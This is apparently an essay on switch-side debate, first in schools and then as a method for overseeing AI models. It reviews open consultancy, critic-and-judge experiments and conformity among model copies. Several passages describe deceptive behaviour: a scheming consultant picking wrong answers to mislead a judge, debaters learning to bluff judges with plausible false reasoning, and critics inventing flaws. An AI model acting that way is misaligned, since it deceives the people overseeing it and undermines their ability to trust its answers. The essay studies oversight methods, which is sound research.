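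The disagreement continues outside the speech journals. Two recent critics, Ellis and Hovagimian, complain that debaters never deliberate about what they believe or should believe. They prefer the Ethics Bowl, a competition in which students reach their own conclusions and defend them. *Debating Debate*, from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, answers that debaters know exactly what they believe after a season of defending every argument on both sides, though it adds that the Ethics Bowl is also valuable.

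Roosevelt predicted that a season of debating would weaken students' convictions, while Muir predicted that it would give them better-founded ones. Neither side settled the matter by argument, but psychologists can study questions like this by measuring people's beliefs before and after they argue an assigned side.

### Day's duty and Greene and Hicks's suspicion

Dennis Day's reply, "The Ethics of Democratic Debate" (1966), is more radical. Day worried little that debating might weaken students' convictions, because he thought people with too much conviction were a greater threat to democracy. According to Greene and Hicks, he saw the danger as "true believers" gaining power, and thought the best protection was to require students to argue against what they believed.

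Day also answered Murphy by weighing the duty of sincerity against a second duty. People in a democracy agree to accept decisions they dislike because they could argue against them beforehand and can argue for reversing them later. That agreement makes sense only if the debate includes strong versions of the relevant arguments. When an argument has few believers, or only timid or clumsy ones, the decision suffers. Someone who disagrees with a neglected argument may therefore have a duty to make it as persuasively as possible. Day ranked this duty above expressing one's own opinion because it put the quality of the common decision first.

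The China topic is a good example of where this duty applies. The congressman who wrote to the Duke debater said he knew nobody, in Congress or elsewhere, who favoured recognition. If students had argued only from conviction in 1954, and only when it was safe to do so, his side would have met little opposition. But the duty doesn't apply to every resolution. If plenty of able students already believe each side, both sides will be argued anyway, and making everyone switch can be justified only by what students learn from it.

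In "Lost Convictions" (2005), and again in *Debating Conviction*, Greene and Hicks argue that switch-side debate moves a student's conviction from the policy to the procedure, so the student learns to hold an opinion about China lightly and to care intensely about free and full debate. They are examining this commitment to debate, which Day offered as a replacement for arguing from personal belief. They don't want students to argue only from what they believe.

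Greene and Hicks think this transfer had two political effects. During the Cold War, a commitment to free speech helped distinguish the United States from the Soviet Union, as in the Princeton telegrams, so they think defending debate also supported the idea that America was exceptional. They also compare debaters to a class of professionals whose authority depends on appearing detached from what they judge. Just as an art critic learns to set aside the simple pleasure of a painting and enjoy assessing it, a debater learns to set aside a belief, about abortion for instance, and enjoy the contest. On this view, the training looks neutral but produces a particular kind of liberal citizen and makes other ideas of democracy harder to take seriously.

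Eric English and colleagues replied that arguing both sides breaks down the habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them" and so protects people against fundamentalism. They suggested that the decision to keep the China topic may even have helped restrain McCarthy. Greene and Hicks answered that this equates conviction with fundamentalism. Their objection seems fair, because a student can be firmly convinced about recognising China without being a fanatic, and so might not need a remedy for fanaticism.

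The historical argument also has a weakness, because essays by Day and other defenders are good evidence of how educators justified switch-side debate but much weaker evidence of how it affected students. Students may have switched sides for years without becoming especially committed to liberal procedure. Mitchell (2010) addresses the charge by asking what ideological "baggage" the practice carries and how that baggage would affect plans to use switch-side debating to improve government decisions. The answer could differ between institutions, since an agency might use the technique to test a policy without trying to shape anyone's character.

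A more specific objection is that detachment burdens some students more than others. Greene and Hicks report Lawrence Grandpre's argument that tournament debate turns black suffering into a reason for or against a proposal, to be used for a win, and lets white students use black radical ideas against black opponents. Some teams have responded by refusing to defend the resolution and challenging the terms of the contest. Greene and Hicks aren't sure whether this breaks with switch-side debate or is just another way to win a round.

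Debate teams quote Greene and Hicks's "Lost Convictions" in rounds to attack the switch-side method, according to The 3NR's *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, a post on a website for debaters. The post also offers passages for teams that need to respond. A student could therefore attack the practice with Greene and Hicks's words in one round and defend it in the next.

### Does it improve understanding?

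Defenders of debating both sides claim that it improves understanding, because students who want to win from both sides must learn the best arguments for each, including replies to arguments they made earlier that day. In the University of Georgia's *The Project and Switch Side Debate*, a defender of the practice answers the charge of sophistry by saying that people can argue better against an offensive position once they have tried arguing for it. Advocating a position in a round doesn't require believing it afterwards.

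Muir's defence goes further, and Steiner and Panetta (2021) use it in their own defence. Debaters who prepare both cases find that a single side can contain very different values. In Steiner and Panetta's example, a student assigned to oppose a resolution on legalising recreational drugs may propose a better way to legalise them. Both teams then want to change the law but disagree about how.

This partly answers Roosevelt, since the student who favours legalisation has found a way to argue the assigned side without giving up that belief. It also shows that assigning sides guarantees little. The "for" and "against" teams really do disagree, but not about the question the resolution seemed to raise, so a judge who wanted to hear the case for keeping drugs illegal won't hear it.

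To test whether debating both sides helps students understand an issue better, a study would have to compare students who switched sides with others who did as much research but argued one side throughout. This comparison is needed because someone who spends a year researching one resolution should learn a great deal about it in any format. Defenders of switching rely mostly on experience and on the plausible idea that people look harder for arguments they will need.

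### Real clash or stock arguments?

Even a student who knows both cases well may not use that knowledge in a round, because the aim is to win the judge's vote. In 2003 Baldwin complained that speakers in Lincoln–Douglas debate, a one-against-one format in American schools, made ambitious factual claims without detailed evidence to support them. They read a source once, hurriedly, and then referred to it only by its author's surname. A speaker might tell the judge to "extend" that author's analysis, and some of the most respected judges accepted such commands as reasons for a decision, though hardly anyone had examined what the source argued.

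Speed makes this kind of shorthand attractive. Greene and Hicks observe that visitors to a college policy debate first notice how fast everyone talks. A speaker who makes many short arguments can win when the opponent runs out of time to answer them all. The teams then oppose each other vigorously, but perhaps neither has spent long on the strongest point.

Switching sides could discourage stock arguments, because a team that wins with a weak argument in one round may have to answer it in the next and so has a reason to find the flaw. But if judges keep accepting the argument, teams may find it quickest to learn a stock reply. To tell which effect is stronger, researchers would need to check whether debaters adapt repeated arguments to the case in front of them and drop those that have good answers. Counting how often arguments are repeated would not be enough, since teams also have reason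 to repeat good ones.

Rief and Schrader (2021) doubt the civic claims for a related reason. They think policy debate resembles a court of law more than democratic deliberation, because it is designed to push disagreement to the limit. Students may become very good at courtroom argument without becoming better at reaching decisions with other people. That would be a serious failing in civic education, but it matters less when the purpose is to help a judge find the errors in an answer.

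### What applies to a trained model

Roosevelt's complaint about rewarding skill at either side applies to debate training almost unchanged. Suppose two models argue assigned answers against the same set of opponents, and each gets the true answer half the time:

| | Wins with the true answer | Wins with the false answer | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Second model | 60% | 60% | 60% |

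These models would rank equally in a switch-side tournament and receive equal rewards for winning. But when the first model wins, it is twice as likely to have been defending the true answer as the false one. A win by the second gives the judge no evidence about which answer is true, leaving the judge like the *Crimson* writer who still didn't know what to think of an income tax. Researchers can distinguish the models by separating their results by side, but only on questions whose answers they already know, which are not the questions for which they most want debate.

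Practice can raise either of the first two figures. In the letters problem, a model is rewarded as much for finding a better defense of 128 as for finding a better defense of 704. Skill with the weaker case may be part of a college education, but in training a model to give correct answers, it is useful only if it makes the model's opponent better at defending the truth, and it is harmful if the judge can't spot the flaws in the model's arguments.

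Murphy's duty of sincerity has less force in AI debate, because the judge can know that the designer assigned the answers, and a model has no reputation to protect from a hostile congressman. The laboratory defence therefore suits a model better than it suited students in 1954. However, a person who asks the trained system a question outside a debate will take the reply as its best answer rather than an assigned position. Murphy's rule then becomes relevant again, and developers need to find out whether practice at defending false answers has affected what the model says outside debates.

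Roosevelt wanted citizens with strong convictions, Day wanted citizens who could set theirs aside, and Greene and Hicks question the kind of citizen that results. These arguments about civic character don't apply to AI debate, because a debater model doesn't have to be any of these kinds of citizen. But Day's defence of arguing against one's beliefs also relied on students becoming attached to fair procedure, and teachers could encourage that attachment and punish cheating. A reward based only on the verdict gives a model no comparable incentive to avoid a bluff that works, so Day's defence is not a reason to trust a model that has learned to argue this way.

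Day's duty to voice neglected arguments also applies to AI debate, and so does its limit. Someone needs to raise the point about letter 9 against an answer of 128, but a correct solution has no true objections to neglect.

Baldwin's complaint also applies to AI debate, because it was as much about judges as about speakers. Students could get away with saying "extend the analysis" because judges voted for it. If a judge model lowers its score whenever a critic's output includes the objection that a step lacks justification, training will make that objection more frequent, whether or not the critic has checked the step.

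## The view that debaters should choose what to defend

A critic that objects to every solution cannot tell the judge when it has checked one and found it sound. Some researchers would therefore let debaters, rather than the designer, choose what to defend, and would treat a critic's agreement as useful information.

### The trouble with forced lies

Assigning debaters their answers forces some of them to lie, which Irving and colleagues' rules don't do, and rewarding a model for winning then gives it practice at lying. Elasky and Nakasako, who let all their debaters choose what to defend in experiments they published in February 2026, say they don't want to train models to argue deliberately for wrong positions.

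A more practical objection is that when answers are assigned, training can improve only the arguments. In the letters problem, a designer who assigns 704 to one debater and 128 to the other has already chosen the answers, which is the part that matters most to a later user. The model never has to count the typing orders and commit to a total, so training cannot raise its accuracy as a proposer.

Models may also argue badly for answers they would reject. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which non-programmers answered questions about code with the help of debating models. The researchers dropped it after two pilots, chiefly because they couldn't get GPT-4T and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. Weak arguments for the wrong answer make the honest debater's job too easy, so experiments of this kind can make debate look more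 effective than it is.

### Letting an untrusted model choose

It may seem reckless to let a model pick its side if it might be trying to mislead people. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that it can be safe, provided that training rewards the model for being convincing. The method goes like this:

1. An expert model picks one of two answers.
2. It writes a justification.
3. A trusted non-expert reads the justification and estimates the chance that the answer is right. That estimate is the expert's reward.
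4. After training, people ask the expert which answer it would defend, and accept it.

Suppose the best case for 704 would make the non-expert 70% confident in it, and the best case for 128 would make them 55% confident in that. Training then pushes the expert towards 704, even if it would prefer to mislead. This depends on the truth being easier to argue for. If the two cases were equally convincing, a hostile expert could pick the wrong answer every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Roger responds that anyone who knew a question was like that should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

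Roger also thinks open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the correct case has an average convincingness of ε and the wrong case −ε, and each varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of σ. In a debate, the judge picks whichever case turns out more convincing, so the correct one wins with probability Φ(√2·ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, that is about 56%. An open consultant that can't predict the random variation does best by always choosing the correct side, so its answer is right every time.

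That calculation assumes that a case is just as convincing when the judge also reads the opposing case. Akbir Khan, who has run debate experiments with assigned answers, rejects this assumption. Khan could write one plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who reads only one may accept it, but a judge who reads both has to compare them. Khan also sees no reason to expect truth to be more convincing than a lie when nobody opposes the lie, and if it isn't, a scheming consultant will take every chance to deceive. Roger conceded that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, but thought only experiments could show where this starts to matter. The concession seems right, because a model that chooses its own answer in open consultancy still has no opponent to attack it.

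Another of Roger's arguments applies more easily to debate. A model with an assigned answer has little reason to start a long calculation when it can't predict the result, because half the time the result will hurt its case. The debater assigned 128 is better off not adding up the orders for all 128 piles. A model that chooses its answer can add them up first and then defend the result.

Like Elasky and colleagues, Roger objects to a baseline in which the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. In the discussion of Roger's post, a researcher who had used this baseline defended it as a way to measure what supervision adds. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% just by deferring to it, so that contribution is hard to see. Starting every protocol at 50% makes any useful information easier to detect.

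The same researcher thought that the model should still choose its own answer in debate training. Because it was rewarded for winning, the model would defend the answer it thought most likely to win against the second most likely. Roger agreed. The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears, since researchers can assign answers when evaluating a protocol and still let models choose during training.

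### Open debate in 2024

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared assigned and chosen answers on nine sets of 128 two-answer questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. With assigned answers, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Compared with answering alone, debate helped most judges when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. But on questions in mathematics, logic and science with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and Gemma 7B did worse with debate.

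For open debate, the team reused the assigned-answer debates instead of running new ones. They asked the debater model each question directly, then labelled whichever debater had been assigned the model's answer the "protagonist". Overall accuracy in open debate is therefore practically the same as in assigned-answer debate. The comparison shows what judges do when the model's own choice is wrong, but it can't show whether a debater argues differently when it has chosen its side.

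The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept its choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Their overall accuracy was still lower in debate than in consultancy, except that the strongest judge did about equally well in both on the questions without an article and those with images.

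An invented example shows why the less accurate protocol might still be better for training. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an opponent | 80 of 84 | 15 of 16 | 81% |
| With an opponent | 72 of 84 | 9 of 16 | 79% |

Without an opponent, the model wins 95% of the time when it is right and 94% when it is wrong, so training rewards it almost equally for right and wrong answers. With an opponent, it wins 86% of the time when it is right and 56% when it is wrong. This is a good reason to have an opponent, but it doesn't show that the opponent must always disagree.

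Judges in the 2024 study did worse when a consultant argued for a wrong answer it had chosen than when it argued for one the experimenters had assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because a model's own mistakes fall on harder questions. An experiment that assigns errors at random may therefore make a model's real errors look easier to catch than they are.

Roger, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' results, wasn't surprised that open consultancy failed when the consultant was mistaken, since it is meant to extract what a model believes, not to catch its errors. Roger was more interested in whether a consultant trained to be convincing would learn to defend answers it thought were wrong because they were easier to argue for. Kenton and colleagues couldn't answer this because they didn't train their models. They suggested that later work let both debaters choose which answer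 to defend, even if they chose the same one.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose what to defend in experiments in February 2026, with mostly poor results. On coding problems and visual puzzles, judges were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and more accurate in only one. The worst cases came when two debaters each wrote a solution and both were wrong. On the coding problems, a GPT-5-nano judge was right in 11% of these cases after debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think a judge who watches two confident speakers answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Showing the judge the solutions without any speeches worked as well or better in nearly every condition.

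They then worked with Naman Goyal, focusing on debates about a single solution. The proposer writes the solution, and the critic reads it, reasons about it and says whether it agrees. Both then write two more rounds simultaneously, without changing position. The judge, who sees the whole problem and the whole solution, rules the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy with the same solution. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems, which they could mark by running tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one.

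They scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge can get high accuracy by accepting every solution. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 for each verdict is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of solutions rightly given that verdict, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number that should have been given it but weren't. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 75% accurate, but its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.43. A judge that accepts 65 of the 75 right solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.73.

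The table gives the macro-F1 for each pairing of debater and judge. "Opening only" means the judge saw the solution and the critic's first statement but no later speeches. The last column gives the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, first for consultancy and then for debate.

| Debater / judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Opening only | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
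| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.846 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.773 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.752 | 67% → 53% |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairings and made no detectable difference on the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to about 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because that prompt raised the judge's score without a critic. A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post pointed out that macro-F1 can reward a judge just for giving a more even mix of verdicts. The team replied that plain accuracy also rose on the first three pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

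Most of the improvement came from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions, but the Opus pair shows that a critic free to agree can also help a judge accept correct ones. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it tended to reject correct answers to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. When it also read the critic's opening, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct solutions and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. A critic required to object every time couldn't have endorsed the correct solutions.

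### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats what the critic says as a claim to check. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but this wasn't enough to produce a gain in two of them. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, tending to summarise the critic's view. Because both conditions failed together in both pairings, the data can't show whether either failure alone would have been enough to prevent a gain. With only five pairings, the team presents the rule as a hypothesis.

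A further test supports the first condition. The team kept the larger Qwen pair's transcripts but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written them. The consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 and the debate score hardly moved, so the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to about 3. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference to the larger Qwen pair's score and lowered the smaller pair's by almost 6 points, which suggests that the judge benefits from an independent check and not just from more text.

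The evidence for the second condition is weaker than it looks in the table. The Qwen3.5-35B judge nearly always did some working of its own, but its recall, the share of cases it caught, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain part of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues say in their post that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view. A judge can evidently do its own working and still follow the critic to a wrong answer. Judges can also fail in the opposite way. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. They traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own logic, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

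The later speeches added nothing measurable. On the three pairings that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. The 2024 experiments similarly found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. One written critique therefore seems to be enough for judging a solution, at least with untrained debaters. Elasky and colleagues don't extend the finding to training, where rebuttals might teach the models something even if they rarely change a verdict.

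In June 2026, the team added competition mathematics and reported gains over consultancy for two of three pairings. One of these gains is doubtful evidence that the critic helps, because the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's speeches in its own defence had misled the judge, and debate only brought the score back to about where it was without them.

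### A grader or an adversary?

The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also saw a critic that is free to agree as part of a grader rather than an adversary. The commenter argued that research on supervising stronger models needs to test debaters that are really trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description but replied that they wanted to train models on both the version where the critic can agree and the zero-sum one, and that letting the critic choose its stance made the comparison with open consultancy fairer.

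Their own results fit the commenter's description. The judges that gained ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, one statement from the critic produced the whole gain, and using the stronger model as the judge achieved nearly as much. The critic is still useful, since a weak judge needs a good second opinion. But these critics were untrained, and they mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions, rarely by inventing flaws. The commenter's objection matters more once training begins, because a critic that can agree without penalty may stop looking for flaws, and a critic rewarded only for rejections may invent them.

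The team proposes a mixed-sum reward to avoid both problems. If the critic gains one point for winning a disagreement and loses one for losing it, objecting to a correct solution raises its expected reward only when it is more likely to win than lose. The penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer is harder to apply because, without an answer key, an answer counts as wrong only if the judge rejects it. If the judge makes the same mistake as the debaters, they receive no penalty.

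### What would decide it

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to train the same model on the same tasks with the same judge, and vary only whether the critic is free to agree. Kenton and colleagues came close in 2026. They tried both their "Honest Broker" prompt and one that told the critic to attack every solution, but they used the same reward for both, so the freedom to agree existed only in the prompt. A proper test would let one critic agree honestly without being penalized and give the other a reason to object every time, while keeping the length limits, number of speeches and amount of training the same.

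The critic would need to start out better than the judge at spotting errors, because Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that neither version is likely to help otherwise. The test would also need several runs of each version, because the difference may be small. In the DeepMind run, debate training beat training without a critic by only about two percentage points at its best. The main measure should be how often the proposer is right on new problems. Researchers could also plant errors in some solutions, then count how often each critic finds them and how often it attacks a sound solution. If the free critic stops finding planted errors during training, that would favour assigning it to object. If it keeps finding them and the proposer becomes more accurate than it does with a critic that always objects, there would be little reason to forbid agreement.

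## Do debaters disagree when no side is assigned?

Debaters who can choose what to defend may choose the same thing. A team developing debate training in 2026 asked two debaters to write a solution each, without assigning either a position. The debaters often produced essentially the same solution, then agreed when the rules allowed it and otherwise argued over superficial or irrelevant details. The team gave no figures for how often this happened, but it found meaningful disagreement easier to get from a proposer and a critic.

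Agreement does no harm when the shared solution is right. But if both debaters wrongly answer 128 to the letters problem, neither has a reason to bring up letter 9, and the judge will probably take their agreement as evidence that 128 is right.

### Why copies of one model agree

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same knowledge and the same gaps. They differ only by chance, because a model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates. Two copies may therefore begin a solution differently and reach different answers. But if the model reliably overlooks letter 9, both copies will overlook it however they begin.

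In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, at the model's least random setting. All five copies gave the same answer to 3,852 of the questions. The published accuracy figures imply that roughly 550 of those unanimous answers were wrong. The copies discussed only the roughly 1,050 questions on which they disagreed, so the shared errors went unchallenged.

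More randomness produces more variety at the start, but the variety may not last. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model discuss problems over three rounds. A higher randomness setting lowered the copies' initial agreement by 8.9 percentage points on maths problems and 3.1 points on science and logic questions. By the end of the discussion, they agreed about as much as they did at the lower setting. Debaters in training may also converge because both can learn which side the judge favours.

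### Yielding to a reason or to a crowd

Both studies concern multi-agent debate, in which models are not rewarded for winning, so they show how models behave by default, not how they would behave if trained with a zero-sum reward.

A model may change its answer after reading another's because it found a better argument, because it was outnumbered, or just because someone asked again. To separate these causes, Hao and colleagues had each copy reconsider its first answer in three separate sessions: alone, after seeing the other four copies' answers, and after seeing their reasoning as well. If the same change occurred in more than one session, the table counts it only under the one where the copy saw the least information. In the last two rows, the copy switched to an answer that another copy had given.

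| What the copy saw | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own first answer | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The copy changed its answer without any outside influence in 37% of the 5,200 cases, so counting all changed answers greatly overstates the effect of discussion. Of the copies that kept their answers when alone, 29% switched after seeing the others' answers without any arguments.

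This may be conformity or a reasonable response to the other copies' answers, which are also evidence. When at least one of the others was right, wrong copies moved to the right answer 33% of the time. Right copies moved to a wrong answer 24% of the time. Both figures are adjusted for how many others shared the copy's first answer. The larger problem was that about half of the wrong copies that had held firm alone had no correct answer to move to among the others' answers.

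In the last row, copies that changed their answers only after reading the others' reasoning went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right, so reading the arguments didn't reliably help them pick out the good ones.

GPT-4o's accuracy also depended heavily on how many of its peers were right. When the researchers controlled this in a separate test with four peers, its accuracy was 14% with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three. A single copy that had noticed letter 9 would struggle to persuade the rest of such a group.

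Hao and colleagues also tested what makes a wrong answer persuasive. They used 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. They gave each model a correct answer, presented as its own earlier answer, and then showed it a wrong answer from a single peer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
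|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| An assertion that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible false reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates would be lower on ordinary questions. GPT-4o was easier to mislead with text that merely resembled reasoning, while DeepSeek was harder to mislead that way, but false reasoning about the specific question worked best on all three models. So a model can change its answer without having been given a better argument, and a judge with the same weakness would reward debaters for bluffing.

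### Does the discussion help?

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared discussion with two alternatives. In the first, private revision, each copy of a model reconsidered its answer without seeing the others' answers. In the second, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems, which controls for the effect of having more to read. Ten copies then voted on the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

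| Model and task | One attempt by one copy | Discussion | Private revision | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, maths | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1, maths | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Ministral 3, maths | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5, science and logic | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1, science and logic | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| Ministral 3, science and logic | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

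Discussion never beat private revision, and it used two to three times as much text. Llama's differences could be due to chance, and Ministral's poor maths result is probably partly due to a tight length limit that left some answers unfinished. The Qwen results are harder to dismiss. On science and logic, 90% of Qwen's copies backed the most common answer after discussion, compared with 82% after private revision, but the group was right less often after discussion.

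Bertalanič and Fortuna also argue that groups discard correct answers. On those same questions, at least one Qwen copy had the right answer 74.3% of the time, but the vote was right only 60.7% of the time. This gap is weak evidence because some copies will be right by luck on a multiple-choice test. Ten copies guessing independently among four options would produce at least one right answer 94% of the time.

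*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* reports more favourable results. In 6,525 discussions, each among three copies of the same model, 804 wrong majorities became correct and 251 correct majorities became wrong. Skipping the discussions would have prevented both kinds of change and lowered accuracy by 8.5 points.

But some of those corrections might have happened without any discussion. In a follow-up, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than discussion when a tied vote counted as wrong. When a tie earned the average credit for picking randomly among the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better. Much of the benefit of discussion therefore came from breaking ties. Bertalanič and Fortuna broke ties using the copies' stated confidence, which may partly explain why they found no such benefit.

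Panels of models that reason at length before answering also lose some correct majorities and correct some wrong ones. With little reasoning, panels of gpt-oss-20b lost 43 of 1,384 correct majorities and corrected 78 of 488 wrong ones. With more reasoning, they lost 33 of 1,491 and corrected 49 of 402.

Hao and colleagues found that discussion and private revision produced the same accuracy in the final vote, 77.35% across the 4,900 questions. Compared with private revision, discussion made 107 group answers right and another 107 wrong. Together, the three studies suggest that copies of a model gain little from each other beyond what they could gain by checking their own work.

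### Telling models to argue or to agree

A designer might try to preserve useful disagreement by giving the models an instruction. Yao and colleagues wrote eight instructions, ranging from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Despite its name, the troublemaker instruction only tells the model to put accuracy first, even if that means disagreeing. The peacemaker instruction tells it to please the other models, even at the expense of accuracy.

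Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 83.62% on a test of common sense without any of these instructions. Across 45 combinations of instructions, their scores ranged from 81.98%, with two peacemakers, to 83.87%. The best combination answered three more of the 1,221 questions correctly than the pair did without instructions, which could easily be luck. When Qwen debated Llama 3.3 70B, scores ranged from 78.95% to 82.06%, with two troublemakers scoring highest, compared with 81.00% without instructions. Qwen answering alone scored 85.50%.

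Yao and colleagues recommend mixing troublemakers with peacemakers, but their results on this test better support the simpler conclusion that telling models to please each other does some harm, while they benefit little from being told to be independent.

Hao and colleagues first gave an instruction encouraging independence to copies that had been consistently right on their own but seemed likely to give in to others. Changes from right to wrong fell by 13.6 points and accuracy rose by 14.6. But choosing those copies required knowing the right answers. When the researchers chose copies using only information available before the discussion, the instruction made them less likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong. Changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 points, changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1, and accuracy showed no detectable improvement.

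Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested more combative instructions in groups of two or three models that replied to each other about 50 opinion questions from international surveys. A hostile instruction told a model to stress-test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason, while a friendly one told it to seek common ground. Models reported strong agreement in 10% to 19% of replies under the hostile instruction, 71% to 96% under the friendly one, and 65% to 92% with neither. But in every type of group, models kept their initial answer more than 92% of the time.

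In one hostile exchange, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, both completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. Terra still challenged two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and kept its answer. The instruction improved the reasoning, but neither model argued for the statement.

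Qian also secretly told some models to oppose the central conclusion of the message they were answering. The models that received these objections reported leaning towards disagreement in 76% of replies, up from 26%. Yet they changed their answers only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary discussions.

Opinion questions have no correct answers, so this experiment can't show whether the forced objections were any good. A debater also doesn't have to persuade its opponent if it can inform a judge. Yao and colleagues found that two copies of Qwen scored 66.6% on MMLU-Pro when they discussed the answers and 71.1% when a third copy chose between their answers. Some of that gain may come from having a tie-breaker, but the result suggests that a disagreement can help a third party even when the debaters can't resolve it.

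### Rules that build in a difference

Removing assigned sides therefore doesn't by itself produce independent opponents, and telling models to disagree mostly changes how they talk. Another option is to write the rules so that the two sides can't defend the same position.

At OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, developed such rules through debates between people about physics puzzles. One person honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a worse one. Even with different answers, the debaters often repeated their most persuasive points instead of examining the disagreement. The honest debater also seemed to do worse when it could only attack the other's argument and never present its own. The resulting rules have both sides do both:

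1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The judge must decide whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added.
2. Both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four short claims.
3. Both then object to parts of the other's argument.
4. Each debater accepts or challenges the objections to its own argument.
5. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. This continues until no challenges remain or the debate reaches its length limit, and the last round decides the winner.

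Under these rules, debaters narrow a dispute over a false count of primes much as they did in Irving and colleagues' version of debate. For instance, if one debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, the two end up disputing whether there are one or two between 5 and 10.

A debater might still defend the false claim successfully by using "between" to include 5 in one part of the argument and exclude it in another. To prevent this, the other debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know how the argument has developed since. The opponent then has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself.

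These rules guarantee a disagreement, but not that it concerns the most important flaw. Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on. When debaters share an error, such as two copies both overlooking letter 9, the judge may therefore treat it as an established fact. Barnes and colleagues reason that honesty is still the best strategy if the assumption makes it win whenever one debater really is honest, but they hadn't worked out how the assumption would affect training.

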